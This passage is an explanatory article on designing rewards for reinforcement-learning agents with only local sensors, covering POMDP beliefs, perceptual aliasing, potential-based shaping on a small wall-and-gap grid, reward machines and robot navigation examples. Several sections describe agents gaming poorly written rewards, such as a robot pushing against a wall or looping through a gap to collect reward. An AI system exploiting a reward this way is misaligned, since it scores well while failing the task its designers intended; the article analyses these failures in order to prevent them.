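# Rewards from Local Sensors for Tasks Defined over the Whole Environment

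## What the agent senses, what the task is about, and where the reward is computed

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. A designer has to write the rule that produces this number. For a board game the rule is short, because the program that computes the reward has the whole board in memory. Robots, vehicles and many simulated agents sense only what is close to them, yet success at the tasks people give them often depends on the state of the whole environment. The designer then has to turn that condition into a number that some available instrument can supply at every step.

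For example, a robot might operate on a floor of a hundred square cells, with a wall running east to west across the middle and one opening somewhere along it. The robot starts in the southern half and must reach the northern half. It has four touch sensors, one on each side, which detect whether something blocks the way in that direction, but none of them detects whether the robot is north of the wall.

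### A robot that feels only what it touches

The standard model for such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It came from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected it to work in artificial intelligence.

The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent senses it. Here, it consists of the robot's cell and the location of the opening. An observation is what the sensors report at one step, here four yes-or-no readings. The history is every observation and action so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, based on either the latest observation or the history. "Follow the wall east until the north sensor reads clear, then drive north" is a policy that needs some history, because a clear north sensor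 indicates an opening only if the robot has been following the wall.

The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. For this task, it could be 1 for every step in the northern half and 0 elsewhere. This reward gives no guidance to a robot that has never crossed, so designers often add shaping rewards for progress along the way. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ at 0.95, a robot that crosses at step 20 and stays there gets a return of about 7.2, and one that crosses at step 40 gets about 2.6.

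Two further functions complete the POMDP. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, a command to drive north sometimes fails because the wheels slip. The observation function gives the probability of each reading in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events.

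One can compute a belief, a probability distribution over states, from the two functions and a history. Each update moves the old probabilities forward with the transition function, multiplies each by the probability of the sensor's reading in that state, and rescales them to sum to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues work through a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the only sensor reports whether the agent is on it. A command to go east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent west, and an agent blocked by the end of the corridor stays put. The agent starts with equal probability in the first, second or fourth cell. After one command to go east and no sign of the goal, the probabilities for the four cells are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The belief changes even though the sensor gives the same reading both times,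 because an agent that had started further west would probably have reached the goal by then.

### Three places to compute the reward

R takes the state as its input, so something has to supply the state or a stand-in for it.

A simulator can compute the reward directly. It stores the simulated robot's coordinates, and a line of code can check them against the wall's position. These coordinates are called privileged information because the training process reads them but the policy never does. This arrangement needs no reward sensors, but the simulator must be close enough to the real floor that a policy trained in one works on the other. The reward is also unavailable outside the simulator. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) points out that the policy therefore cannot keep learning after deployment. In an ordinary room, the robot must get its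 reward from its own sensor readings unless someone fits the room with instruments, according to *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

The second option is to observe the agent from outside, with instruments installed in the room. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an example with the four-legged Minitaur robot. The robot sensed its eight motor angles, the roll and pitch of its body, and how fast roll and pitch were changing. These readings don't give the distance walked, so a motion-capture system measured it with external cameras. The main term of the reward function rewarded the distance gained at each step, and smaller terms penalised abrupt movements, leaning, and front legs folded under the body. After about two hours and 400 attempts, the robot walked at 0.32 metres per second. Although it had trained only on flat ground,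 it succeeded in all ten trials on a slope, wooden blocks and steps. The policy ran without the cameras, but any further learning from that reward would have needed them.

Other instruments outside the robot are simpler. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) mentions an inertial sensor that measured the angles of a door and its handle. Lin and colleagues add scales under the objects and a second robot arm that holds them, and note that rope, cloth and food have no good place to attach a sensor.

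The outside observer can also be a person, who may leave. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses this case to separate the task from its score. After the supervisor leaves, the agent sees no reward, but the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. A POMDP hides the state from the agent, and a monitored MDP can also hide the reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) defines the goal as the actual reward, including any part the agent never sees. So a robot that leaves the motion-capture room still has the same task but no way to score it.

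The third option is to use the agent's own sensors. This needs no equipment beyond what the robot carries, so the reward can be computed wherever the robot goes. Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020), in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, built walking rewards from joint encoders and inertial sensors alone, so that learning could continue outside the laboratory. These sensors do not measure forward speed, so the researchers estimated it by assuming that the lowest foot is on the ground and does not slip. They acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold, but the estimate was good enough for a simulated six-legged robot to learn to walk forward at 0.59 metres per second in 170 episodes of 20 seconds each, under an hour of experience. The same reward definitions were used for nine types of robot, including a real four-legged one.

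Forward speed is a favourable case, though, because it concerns the robot's own body and the ground under it. Whether the robot is north of a wall depends on the floor plan, so it can't be inferred from joint angles, whatever we assume about the feet. For tasks like this, the designer needs a way to convert a reward defined on states into one defined on sensor readings.

### Paying the average over what the history leaves open

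There is an exact way to do it. For each history h, take the states the robot might be in, weight each by its probability given h, and pay the average reward:

R̄(h, a) = E[R(s, a) | h]

If the history makes it 90% likely that the robot has crossed, R̄ pays 0.9. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, call this the history reward function. For any policy that acts on histories, replacing R by R̄ leaves the expected return unchanged. The proof takes two lines, for the reward at any step t:

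E[R(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[ E[R(sₜ, aₜ) | hₜ, aₜ] ]

= E[ R̄(hₜ, aₜ) ]

The first line is the law of total expectation: averaging within groups and then across them gives the overall average. The second line holds because the policy chose aₜ from hₜ alone. Given hₜ, the action therefore carries no extra information about the state, and the inner average is R̄. Multiplying both ends by γᵗ and summing over all steps shows that the two expected returns are equal. Since this is true of every such policy, the two rewards rank policies in the same order and have the same best policy.

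Suppose 100 episodes pass through the same history, and the robot is actually across in 90 of them. The state reward is 1 in those 90 episodes and 0 in the other 10, while the averaged reward is 0.9 in all 100, so both total 90.

The proof assumes that the policy has no information beyond the history. If the robot could read the state reward while acting, a reward of 1 would reveal the crossing, so the history would have to include the reward as another observation.

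Kaelbling and colleagues give the same formula in terms of beliefs, and they concede that it looks odd, since the agent seems to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of transitions and observations, so its probabilities are the true frequencies. The guarantee depends entirely on the model being correct. Suppose the floor near the wall is slippery and the model omits this. The robot drives north, its wheels spin, and the computed probability of having crossed climbs to 0.9, while in fact it crosses one time in ten. The robot then receives a reward of 0.9 for behaviour worth 0.1, and training will favour that behaviour over a correctly modelled route that succeeds half the time.

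Correct models are hard to obtain, especially for cameras, because nobody can write down the probability of every possible image. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) replace that part of the model with an image classifier. Their belief update matches the standard one if the classifier is exact. To handle classifier errors, they either discard uncertain predictions or give them less weight. This made their system more robust to corrupted images, but it does not guarantee that the update matches the standard one.

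Storing the history also takes memory, which grows with every step. A belief is a sufficient summary of the history, and sometimes a much smaller summary is enough. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that senses only which of four areas it is in. It must fetch a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere; sitting down too early ends the episode without reward. One stored bit, recording whether the agent has reached the toilet, is enough to compute the reward. The paper uses a reward machine for this, a small automaton that changes state on certain events and gives reward according to its state. But the policy also needs to keep track of the key, which the bit doesn't record, so a memory large enough to compute the reward can be too small for the agent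 to act well. In many current systems, a neural network learns the summary instead of computing it with the belief formula, and nothing ensures that it keeps the information the reward depends on.

The equivalence between R and R̄ also does not extend from rewards to predictions of future reward. Many training methods use a critic, a function that estimates the return still to come and guides the policy's updates. The critic is used only during training, so it can read the simulator's state, but the state alone may not determine the expected return. For example, two robots may be in the same cell beside the wall when only one of them felt the opening five steps ago. Their states and immediate rewards are identical, but the first robot's policy can head straight for the opening, while the second's has to search. Baisero and Amato proved that a value computed from the state alone is in general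 not well defined for a policy with memory, and that where it is well defined it is generally biased. A critic that reads both state and history avoids the problem. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the policy's own memory can replace the full history without introducing bias. In its experiments, this version reached the same final return as the critic with the full history, and did so faster. Its advantage over a state-only critic, in an arena with walls, was marginal, so the theoretical flaw does not always reduce performance much in practice.

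### States that the readings cannot separate

Four yes-or-no sensors give at most sixteen different readings, and the floor has a hundred cells, so many cells must share a reading. This is aliasing, in which two different states produce the same observation. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) named it perceptual aliasing in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* illustrates it with a robot that sees only forward and should back up if there is a battery charger behind it.

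Aliasing causes the most harm when the reward depends only on the latest reading. A designer might give a reward of 1 for "obstacle to the south" because a robot that has just crossed, and stands against the northern face of the wall, gets that reading. But a robot at the southern edge of the starting half gets the same reading. The easiest way to collect the reward is therefore to back up against the rear wall and stay there. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores high on the reward as written and low on the task. The robot has not interfered with its sensors, and every reading is accurate. A reward that depends on the history avoids this problem, because a robot that has driven only south since the start has not crossed.

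Rewarding failures does more harm than missing successes. Lin and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target and deliberately corrupted the reward. When they withheld the reward from a large share of the successes, the arm still learned the task. When they rewarded failures, performance fell sharply as the error rate rose, since each false reward draws the agent back to the wrong place. They therefore propose giving a reward only when the observation exactly matches a goal observation, which rules out false rewards. However, their argument assumes that each observation corresponds to one state. The touch robot violates that assumption on most of the floor, and it can get exactly the same reading south of the wall as north of it.

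Cameras reduce aliasing but don't remove it. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reproduce simulator rewards from two camera views of a robot arm, using the second view to reduce the number of hidden objects. When they tested how it ranked pairs of moments by reward, it agreed with the simulator on more than 80% of pairs whose true rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 of the full range. Accuracy dropped for larger differences, although ordinary noise should make those pairs easier to rank. Krack and colleagues trace the drop to moments that look alike but have very different rewards. For example, the network cannot pick out the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper. It scores each moment from the current images alone.

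How much a history adds depends on the task. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. In the hardest version, the agent observes only whether its last shot hit. Perfect memory would give it a table of all its hits and misses, but the full state also includes the ships' positions, which no amount of memory can fully supply.

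Aliasing harms policies as well as rewards, and the loss has no upper limit. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan show this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and switches to the other state, while the other action gives −R and changes nothing. The rewarded action differs between the states. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that senses the state gets a return of 10. Always taking the same action returns −8 at best, and choosing by coin toss returns 0 on average. Alternating the two actions returns at least 8 and needs only one bit of memory. The gaps between these returns grow in proportion to R.

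Some aliasing remains no matter how much memory the agent has. Suppose two rooms have the same layout, one on each side of the wall, and a coin toss decides which one the robot is shut in. Whatever it does, it could have collected the same history in the other room. A reward computed from that history is therefore the same in both rooms, although the task is done in only one of them. The averaged reward is 0.5 throughout, which is correct on average but wrong in every episode. Fixing this requires a new source of information, such as another sensor or an outside observer, rather than a better learning algorithm or a longer memory.

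The actions in a history can sometimes show whether the robot has crossed the wall when the readings do not. Suppose the robot faces two doors that feel the same to pass through and lead to rooms that feel the same. The left door leads across the wall, and the right one leads into a closed room on the southern side. The two histories then differ only in the choice of door. Given a correct map, the averaged reward is 1 after the left door and 0 after the right. Without the map, the robot could not learn which door to take from its own readings, however long it practised. If the reward were computed from a ceiling camera, the robot would learn this in a few trials. It could then go left every time with the camera switched off, even though its own readings would never confirm that it had crossed.

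## Finding a gap in a wall on a small grid

On a grid small enough to check by hand, four ways of rewarding the same task give very different results. The grid has nine columns and seven rows, and positions are written as (column, row), counted from the bottom left. A wall fills column 5 except for one gap at (5,6). The robot starts at (2,1), left of the wall, and must reach a target at (8,1), on the right.

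```
row 7   . . . . # . . . .
row 6   . . . . . . . . .
row 5   . . . . # . . . .
row 4   . . . . # . . . .
row 3   . . . . # . . . .
row 2   . . . . # . . . .
row 1   . S . . # . . T .
```

Each move takes the robot one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall or the outer edge leaves it where it is. The episode ends when the robot reaches the target. The discount factor γ is 0.95, and the reward for the first move is not discounted. The shortest route goes up to the gap, through it and back down, and takes 16 moves.

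The robot has four contact sensors, which detect whether each neighbouring cell is blocked. It also picks up a signal from a beacon at the target, which passes through the wall. The reading is 1/(1+d), where d is the number of moves to the target, ignoring the wall. At the start d is 6, so the reading is 1/7.

The contact sensors give only ten different patterns over the 57 open cells. The gap, which is blocked above and below, is the only cell with a unique pattern. The other nine patterns all occur on both sides of the wall, and the start and the target share one of them. The beacon removes some of this ambiguity, but not all of it. For example, (3,2) and (7,6) are on opposite sides of the wall, but at both cells nothing is blocked and the beacon reads 1/7, so the latest readings alone can't always show whether the robot has crossed.

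### Paying only on arrival

The simplest reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The robot can compute it from its own sensors, because the beacon reads 1 only at the target. A 16-move route is worth 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. Longer routes are worth less, and never arriving is worth 0, so this reward ranks policies correctly.

It gives no guidance, though, because a robot that reaches the gap but not the target gets the same zero as one that never leaves its corner. Of about 4.3 billion possible sequences of 16 moves, 441 lead to the target, so a robot choosing at random would reach it in 16 moves about once in ten million attempts. Longer attempts succeed more often, but a random walk still needs several hundred moves on average to arrive.

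Farama Foundation's *WallGap*, part of the MiniWorld collection of simulated 3D environments, is a similar published task. A gap in a wall joins two rooms, and the agent must reach a red box. It sees only a camera image of 60 by 80 pixels, and can turn left, turn right or move forward. The reward for reaching the box is 1 − 0.2 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and the agent gets no other reward. An agent that reaches the box on the last allowed step still gets 0.8, so reaching it matters much more than reaching it quickly.

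### Paying for signs of progress

A designer who wants to help might pay for the gap itself. Its contact pattern occurs nowhere else, so a reward of 1 whenever the robot senses that pattern never goes to the wrong cell. It can still go to the wrong behaviour. Counting from the first entry, a robot that passes through once collects 1. A robot that keeps stepping out and back in collects 1 on every second move:

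1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9025) ≈ 10.3

Staying in the gap by pushing against the wall above it earns even more, 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the designer rewarded only entry, this would no longer work, but stepping in and out would still earn 10.3. Passing through once earns only 1.66, even with the arrival reward eight moves later. The problem is that the agent is rewarded every time for an event that matters only once. Better sensors wouldn't help, since every reading is already accurate and unambiguous.

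The beacon looks like a safer choice, because it measures closeness to the target itself. Suppose the robot receives the beacon reading after every move, plus 1 on arrival. Two moves to the right take it to (4,1), against the wall, where d is 4 and the beacon reads 0.2. It can stay there by pushing against the wall, for a return of

1/6 + 0.95 × 0.2/0.05 ≈ 3.97

Standing at the wall earns a higher return than the best 16-move route to the target, which returns about 2.83, with 2.37 from beacon readings and 0.46 from arriving. That route has to move away from the target, to a cell where the beacon reads only 0.1, and arriving ends all further reward.

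Getting past the wall doesn't solve the problem either. A robot could go round to (7,1), beside the target, and keep pushing against the bottom edge, receiving a reward of 0.5 per move. That policy returns 6.54, more than either of the others, and never finishes the task. Staying there returns 0.5/0.05 = 10 from then on, so the arrival bonus would have to exceed 9 for finishing to give a higher return. With γ at 0.99, it would have to exceed 49. The designer can always find a large enough bonus for a given grid, but has to recalculate it when the reward, the discount or the map changes.

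### Paying for changes in a potential

The fourth reward uses the same beacon differently. It assigns each situation a number Φ, its potential, and pays for changes in that number:

F = γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Here Φ is −d, which the robot can compute from the beacon's reading, since d = 1/reading − 1. The robot still receives a reward of 1 on arrival. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a term of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may change them unless it only rescales the original reward.

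Klassen's (2016) lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses a simulated bicycle to illustrate the problem the paper solved. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. Going forward then gains 2 and coming back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 and the bicycle does best by going in circles. This happened in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards a goal without penalising it for heading away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. If the added reward comes from a potential, the move back loses the 3 that the move forward gained.

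On the grid, the shaping reward F adds exactly 6 to the return of both the 16-move route and standing at the wall. The totals are 6.46 and 6.00, so only the discounted arrival reward separates the two. With Φ fixed at −4, each push against the wall still earns 0.95 × (−4) + 4 = 0.2, the same as the beacon gave before. The first two moves earn 1.25 and 1.20, and the later pushes add 3.61 after discounting, so the discounted total is 1.25 + 1.14 + 3.61 = 6.

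To see why the totals must agree, write Φ₀, Φ₁, …, Φ_N for the potentials along an episode of N moves. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γΦ_N − Φ_N₋₁)

The first bracket contains +γΦ₁ and the second −γΦ₁. The second contains +γ²Φ₂ and the third −γ²Φ₂. Every potential between the first and the last cancels in this way, leaving

γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀

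The 16-move route ends at the target, where Φ = 0, so its total shaping reward is 0 + 6 = 6. The robot at the wall never finishes, and γᴺ × (−4) shrinks towards zero, so it also gets 6. Single moves in a loop can earn shaping reward, and so can every push against the wall, but the terms cancel, so a policy can't raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common misstatement that going round in a loop earns no shaping reward.

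### Potentials from partial readings

The proof doesn't require Φ to be a function of the state. The sum cancels for any sequence of numbers, including numbers computed from aliased readings, from something the robot remembers, or from its entire history. It still cancels if (3,2) and (7,6) get the same potential because they look the same.

Ng and colleagues stated their theorem for policies that act on the full state, but the agent in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of navigation with a limited view, acts on what it sees around it. The cancellation still applies, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same among policies with memory and among policies without it.

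A potential can be wrong everywhere without changing which policy is best, whereas a reward averaged over a belief needs a correct model. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a potential that a vision language model helps produce and that keeps changing during training. Neither the errors nor the changes bias the final ranking of policies. But each step must subtract the same value of Φ that the previous step added, so the designer has to store a noisy reading rather than take it again.

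The two terms left after the cancellation, the starting potential Φ₀ and the final term, must also be the same for every policy. Φ₀ easily meets this condition because the robot takes its first reading before it acts. For the final term, the usual solution is to set the potential to zero when the episode ends. In an episode that never ends, a bounded potential is enough, because γᴺ then shrinks the final term to zero.

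The condition on the ending is easy to violate by accident. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the state with no reward is worth more whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

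Something similar happens on the grid if the designer uses −10 − d instead of −d. The differences between cells are the same, but the target now has a potential of −10. Standing at the wall returns 16 and the 16-move route returns only 12.06, because reaching the target incurs a penalty that the robot at the wall puts off forever. Setting the target's potential to zero makes the route better again, with a return of 16.46 against 16 for the wall. Grześ points out that the potential must also be zero in the cell where a time limit stops an episode. The same cell can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

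*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to potentials that depend on anything in the training record, including whole trajectories from earlier episodes. It requires only that, at each step, the expected value of what remains after cancellation does not depend on the action taken at that step, which is a looser condition than a zero at the end. Almost any bonus can then be made safe by giving it as usual and subtracting it all on the last move. For example, a robot that stands at the wall for an episode of 20 moves collects beacon readings with a discounted total of 2.46 over the first 19. The last move then carries a penalty of 6.51, which also discounts to 2.46. The method excludes bonuses that depend on later actions. It can also teach the agent, for a while, that places visited late in an episode are bad, so a second version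 subtracts the average bonus at every step.

Beliefs can also serve as inputs. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues define potentials over belief states for an agent that plans a few moves ahead. The potential can be an average over the possible states or a measure of how certain the belief is, which rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty. They tested this on a grid of rocks of unknown quality, where the reward is 10 for sampling a good rock, -10 for sampling a bad one, and 10 for leaving. An agent with a short planning horizon tended to leave at once. With a potential that favoured determining the rocks' quality before leaving, the agent earned much more of the original reward. In this setting the potential at the planning horizon must not be zero, because it stands in for everything beyond that horizon.

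### A wrong base reward, or a potential that points into the wall

Shaping preserves the original reward's ranking, even when that ranking is bad. Suppose the designer counts the robot as having arrived when the beacon reads at least 0.2, to allow for noise. The cell at (4,1) then qualifies, although it is on the wrong side of the wall. Ending the episode there takes two moves and gives a return of 0.95, about twice the return for reaching the true target in 16 moves. Adding any potential changes both returns by the same amount, so the robot has the same reason to stop at the wall. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make the related point in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because shaping can't create one.

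The theorem also concerns which policy is best once learning is done, so it gives little information about how long learning takes. With Φ = −d, the 16-move route starts well but then has to go up along the wall, where five consecutive moves earn between −0.75 and −0.55. After seven moves its discounted shaping total is −0.29, while the robot at the wall has 3.21. The route's total doesn't become the higher of the two until move 13. A learner that judges actions by the next few moves will prefer the wall, and shaping may leave it worse off than the plain arrival reward would.

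A potential that measures distance along the actual route removes this trap. The cell at (4,1) is 14 moves from the target by that route, so the first step up the wall would earn 1.65 and pushing against the wall only 0.7. But computing this potential requires a map. A simulator can supply the map as privileged information used only for training, whereas the beacon potential is available wherever there is a beacon.

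*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* compares these two kinds of potential, one based on straight-line distance and one on the shortest path. It argues that the theorem may not carry over to practice because PPO, a widely used training algorithm, uses single rewards, sums over short stretches and a rescaled reward, none of which has the cancellation that occurs in the return of a whole episode.

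The paper also predicts that, in environments where touching lava ends the episode, shaping will increase the number of deaths early in training, when the agent behaves almost at random. Suppose the cell above (4,1) were lava. The potential becomes zero when the episode ends, so stepping into the lava would give a reward of 4, more than any other move on the grid. The total would still be 6, and reaching the target would still be better.

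Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of each cell under optimal play. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every cell. When these estimates started at 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to become stable, and starting them at 0.01 fixed that. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that using a fixed potential in Q-learning is equivalent to adding it to the initial estimates. How much the potential helps therefore depends on what those estimates are.

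Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential, which changes the reward for every step except the last by the same amount. On the grid, using Φ = 4 − d would stop rewarding the agent for standing at (4,1). But the potential must still be zero when the episode ends, so the last move, from a neighbouring cell to the target, would receive −3 from shaping and only 1 for arriving. They acknowledge this drawback and consider their method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which ending the agent reaches.

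A negative potential can also reward small retreats. With Φ = −d and γ = 0.95, a step back is rewarded if its length is less than about 0.053d. No whole-cell retreat on this grid is rewarded, since d would have to exceed 19. A robot that moved a tenth of a cell at a time would be rewarded for backing away whenever d exceeded 1.9.

Other methods keep the optimum without relying on this cancellation. One fades the extra reward to zero during training, so that only the original reward is left at the end. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce another in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, which adjusts the extra reward only when it would change which action is best. They tested their method and the earlier ones on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Their method did better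 than the plain bonus, which isn't guaranteed to keep the optimum, but none of the earlier methods did.

This doesn't contradict the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because that result concerns rewards that must be safe in every environment, while the new method uses the values of actions in the environment at hand. Ideally these would be the true values, but in practice they are estimates from the agent's critics, so the method's guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

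### One remembered bit

The trouble at the wall comes from not knowing which side the robot is on, which one bit of memory can record. The bit starts at 0, for "not crossed". It is set to 1 when the robot is in the gap, moves right and no longer senses the gap pattern. It is set to 0 when the robot leaves the gap to the left, and otherwise stays the same.

This is exact as long as the contact readings are right, because the robot can only change sides through the gap, and the gap's pattern occurs nowhere else. So local readings and the robot's own moves together determine a fact about the whole grid that the latest readings alone can't.

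The robot can now be rewarded for crossing without an incentive to go back and forth. Let Φ be 1 when the bit is set and 0 otherwise, and 0 when the episode ends. Crossing pays 0.95, and each further move on the far side costs 0.05. Stepping back into the gap also costs 0.05, and leaving it to the left costs 1. A round trip is therefore worth

0.95 − 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.9025 × 1 = 0

Under the second reward, going in and out of the gap was worth 10.3. The agent also starts receiving reward sooner. A random sequence of nine moves crosses the wall about once in 12,500 attempts, far more often than a random sequence of 16 moves reaches the target.

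The bit also makes the beacon usable. No wall stands between the robot and the target on the right-hand side, so d is the true distance there. The designer can set Φ to −9 before the robot crosses and to −d afterwards. Φ is then the same in every cell on the left, so it doesn't draw the robot into the wall. The robot gets a reward of 2.35 for crossing and at least 1 for each later move towards the target.

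The policy benefits from the same bit. At (4,6), just before the gap, the robot must go right. To finish in 16 moves, it must later turn down at a cell in row 6, but the contact sensors give the same reading at every candidate cell as at (4,6), with nothing blocked. A fixed rule that uses only these sensors can't do both. With the bit, the robot can follow a short rule: before crossing, it goes right if possible and otherwise up; after crossing, it goes down if possible and otherwise right. This takes exactly 16 moves.

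The idea of making the potential depend on progress goes back to the original work. Klassen's lecture describes one of its experiments, in which an agent on a grid must visit numbered flags in order. The designers enlarged the state to record which flags the agent had collected, and the potential rose with each flag.

### Reward machines

The crossing bit is a simple case of a reward machine, a small automaton that gives rewards based on remembered events. For this grid, the machine needs three states: "not crossed", "crossed" and "arrived". Passing the gap switches it between the first two, and a beacon reading of 1 moves it to the third and gives a reward of 1.

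In *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues adapted these machines to agents that don't sense the full state. A labelling function detects events from the previous observation, the action and the new observation, which is just the information needed for the crossing bit. They call a machine perfect if its internal state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history would. A perfect machine exists whenever the number of possible beliefs is finite.

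The crossing bit does not meet this standard. The bit, the contacts and the beacon have the same values at (2,2) as at (3,3), but moving left takes the robot to the edge from only one of these cells. The bit is still enough for the 16-move rule, so a machine can be imperfect and support optimal behaviour from a given start.

Designers can write the machine by hand when they know which events matter. Toro Icarte and colleagues developed a method for learning it from experience. The method collects episodes from random behaviour, searches for a small machine that best predicts which events can follow which, and then trains a policy that uses the machine's state. If a later episode contradicts the machine's predictions, the method adds that episode to its data and searches again.

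They tested this on three grids where the agent sees only the room it is in. In one, it must find two keys, which may be in the same room or different rooms, and open two doors while carrying one key at a time. Policies trained with learned machines collected far more reward than standard methods, including three with recurrent neural networks for memory. The standard methods made little progress on any of the grids, even after five million steps. But the labelling function was given in advance, and an agent without a detector for "blocked above and below" could not have learned the crossing bit this way.

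As the key and toilet task showed, the search should look for more than the smallest machine that predicts the reward. On the wall grid, the beacon reading alone predicts the arrival reward, so the smallest machine would omit the bit. Wu and colleagues therefore learn two automata, one that predicts rewards and another, which they call a transition machine, that predicts the next observation. Building both directly from recorded episodes was up to a thousand times faster than earlier methods, and an agent using them learned the optimal policy on a 25-by-25 grid. Their method assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, but moves on the key grid went wrong 5% of the time.

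Noise is especially risky for a reward machine because errors persist. If the contact sensors falsely report the gap once and the robot then moves right, the crossing bit is wrong until the robot next passes through the real gap. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses this problem in both learning and running the machines.

### A maze robot and its waypoints

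In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, Singh and Makhabel (2026) trained a controller to steer a simulated MicroDuck, a two-legged robot 25 centimetres tall, through an S-shaped maze. The maze measures 2 metres by 1.2 metres and has three inner walls with gaps at alternating ends. The controller receives eight distance readings to nearby walls, along with the direction and straight-line distance to the goal. When its reward was based on that straight-line distance, the robot walked directly towards the goal and pressed against the nearest wall, which is the behaviour the beacon reward encourages.

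Singh and Makhabel replaced this reward with one based on ten waypoints along the known solution. A counter records the last waypoint reached, and progress p is the fraction of waypoints passed plus a term for closeness to the next one. The agent receives 50 times the change in p at each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Smaller terms reward forward motion and penalise collisions and turning. The agent no longer gets any progress reward for standing against a wall, and it is rewarded for moving away from the goal when the path leads that way.

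The progress term resembles a potential but leaves out γ, so the shaping theorem doesn't strictly apply. The term favours getting further along the path sooner, as the task requires. It also provides much of the guidance, because a trained controller takes about 350 steps and, with γ at 0.99, the goal reward of 100 is discounted to about 3 at the start.

The controller first trained for about seven hours in a simplified flat simulation, where it reached the goal in all of its final 100 test episodes. It then steered the full simulated robot through the maze in all seven runs. A hand-written controller with the same distance sensors also succeeded in all seven, so this maze didn't require learning.

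The waypoint counter is used to compute the reward, but the controller does not receive it as an input. As with other privileged information, the trained controller can work without it if the sensor readings are enough to choose the right turn in each corridor, as they were in this one fixed maze. A different maze would need new waypoints, and someone would have to know the way through before placing them.

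## Robots that drive and fly through narrow openings

When an opening is barely wide enough, a robot can reach the right place and still fail because it is turned a few degrees too far. Designers have built rewards for driving and flying through such openings, mostly by computing them in a simulator, where the opening's exact location is available. The trained robot then has to get through using its own sensors.

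### A tracked robot at a doorway

Tidd, Cosgun and colleagues (2021), in *Passing Through Narrow Gaps with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 90-kilogram tracked robot, 78 cm wide, to drive through doorways 80 to 85 cm wide. The robot belonged to a team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots to search tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. One person supervised each team's robots over a poor connection, so the robots had to operate mostly on their own.

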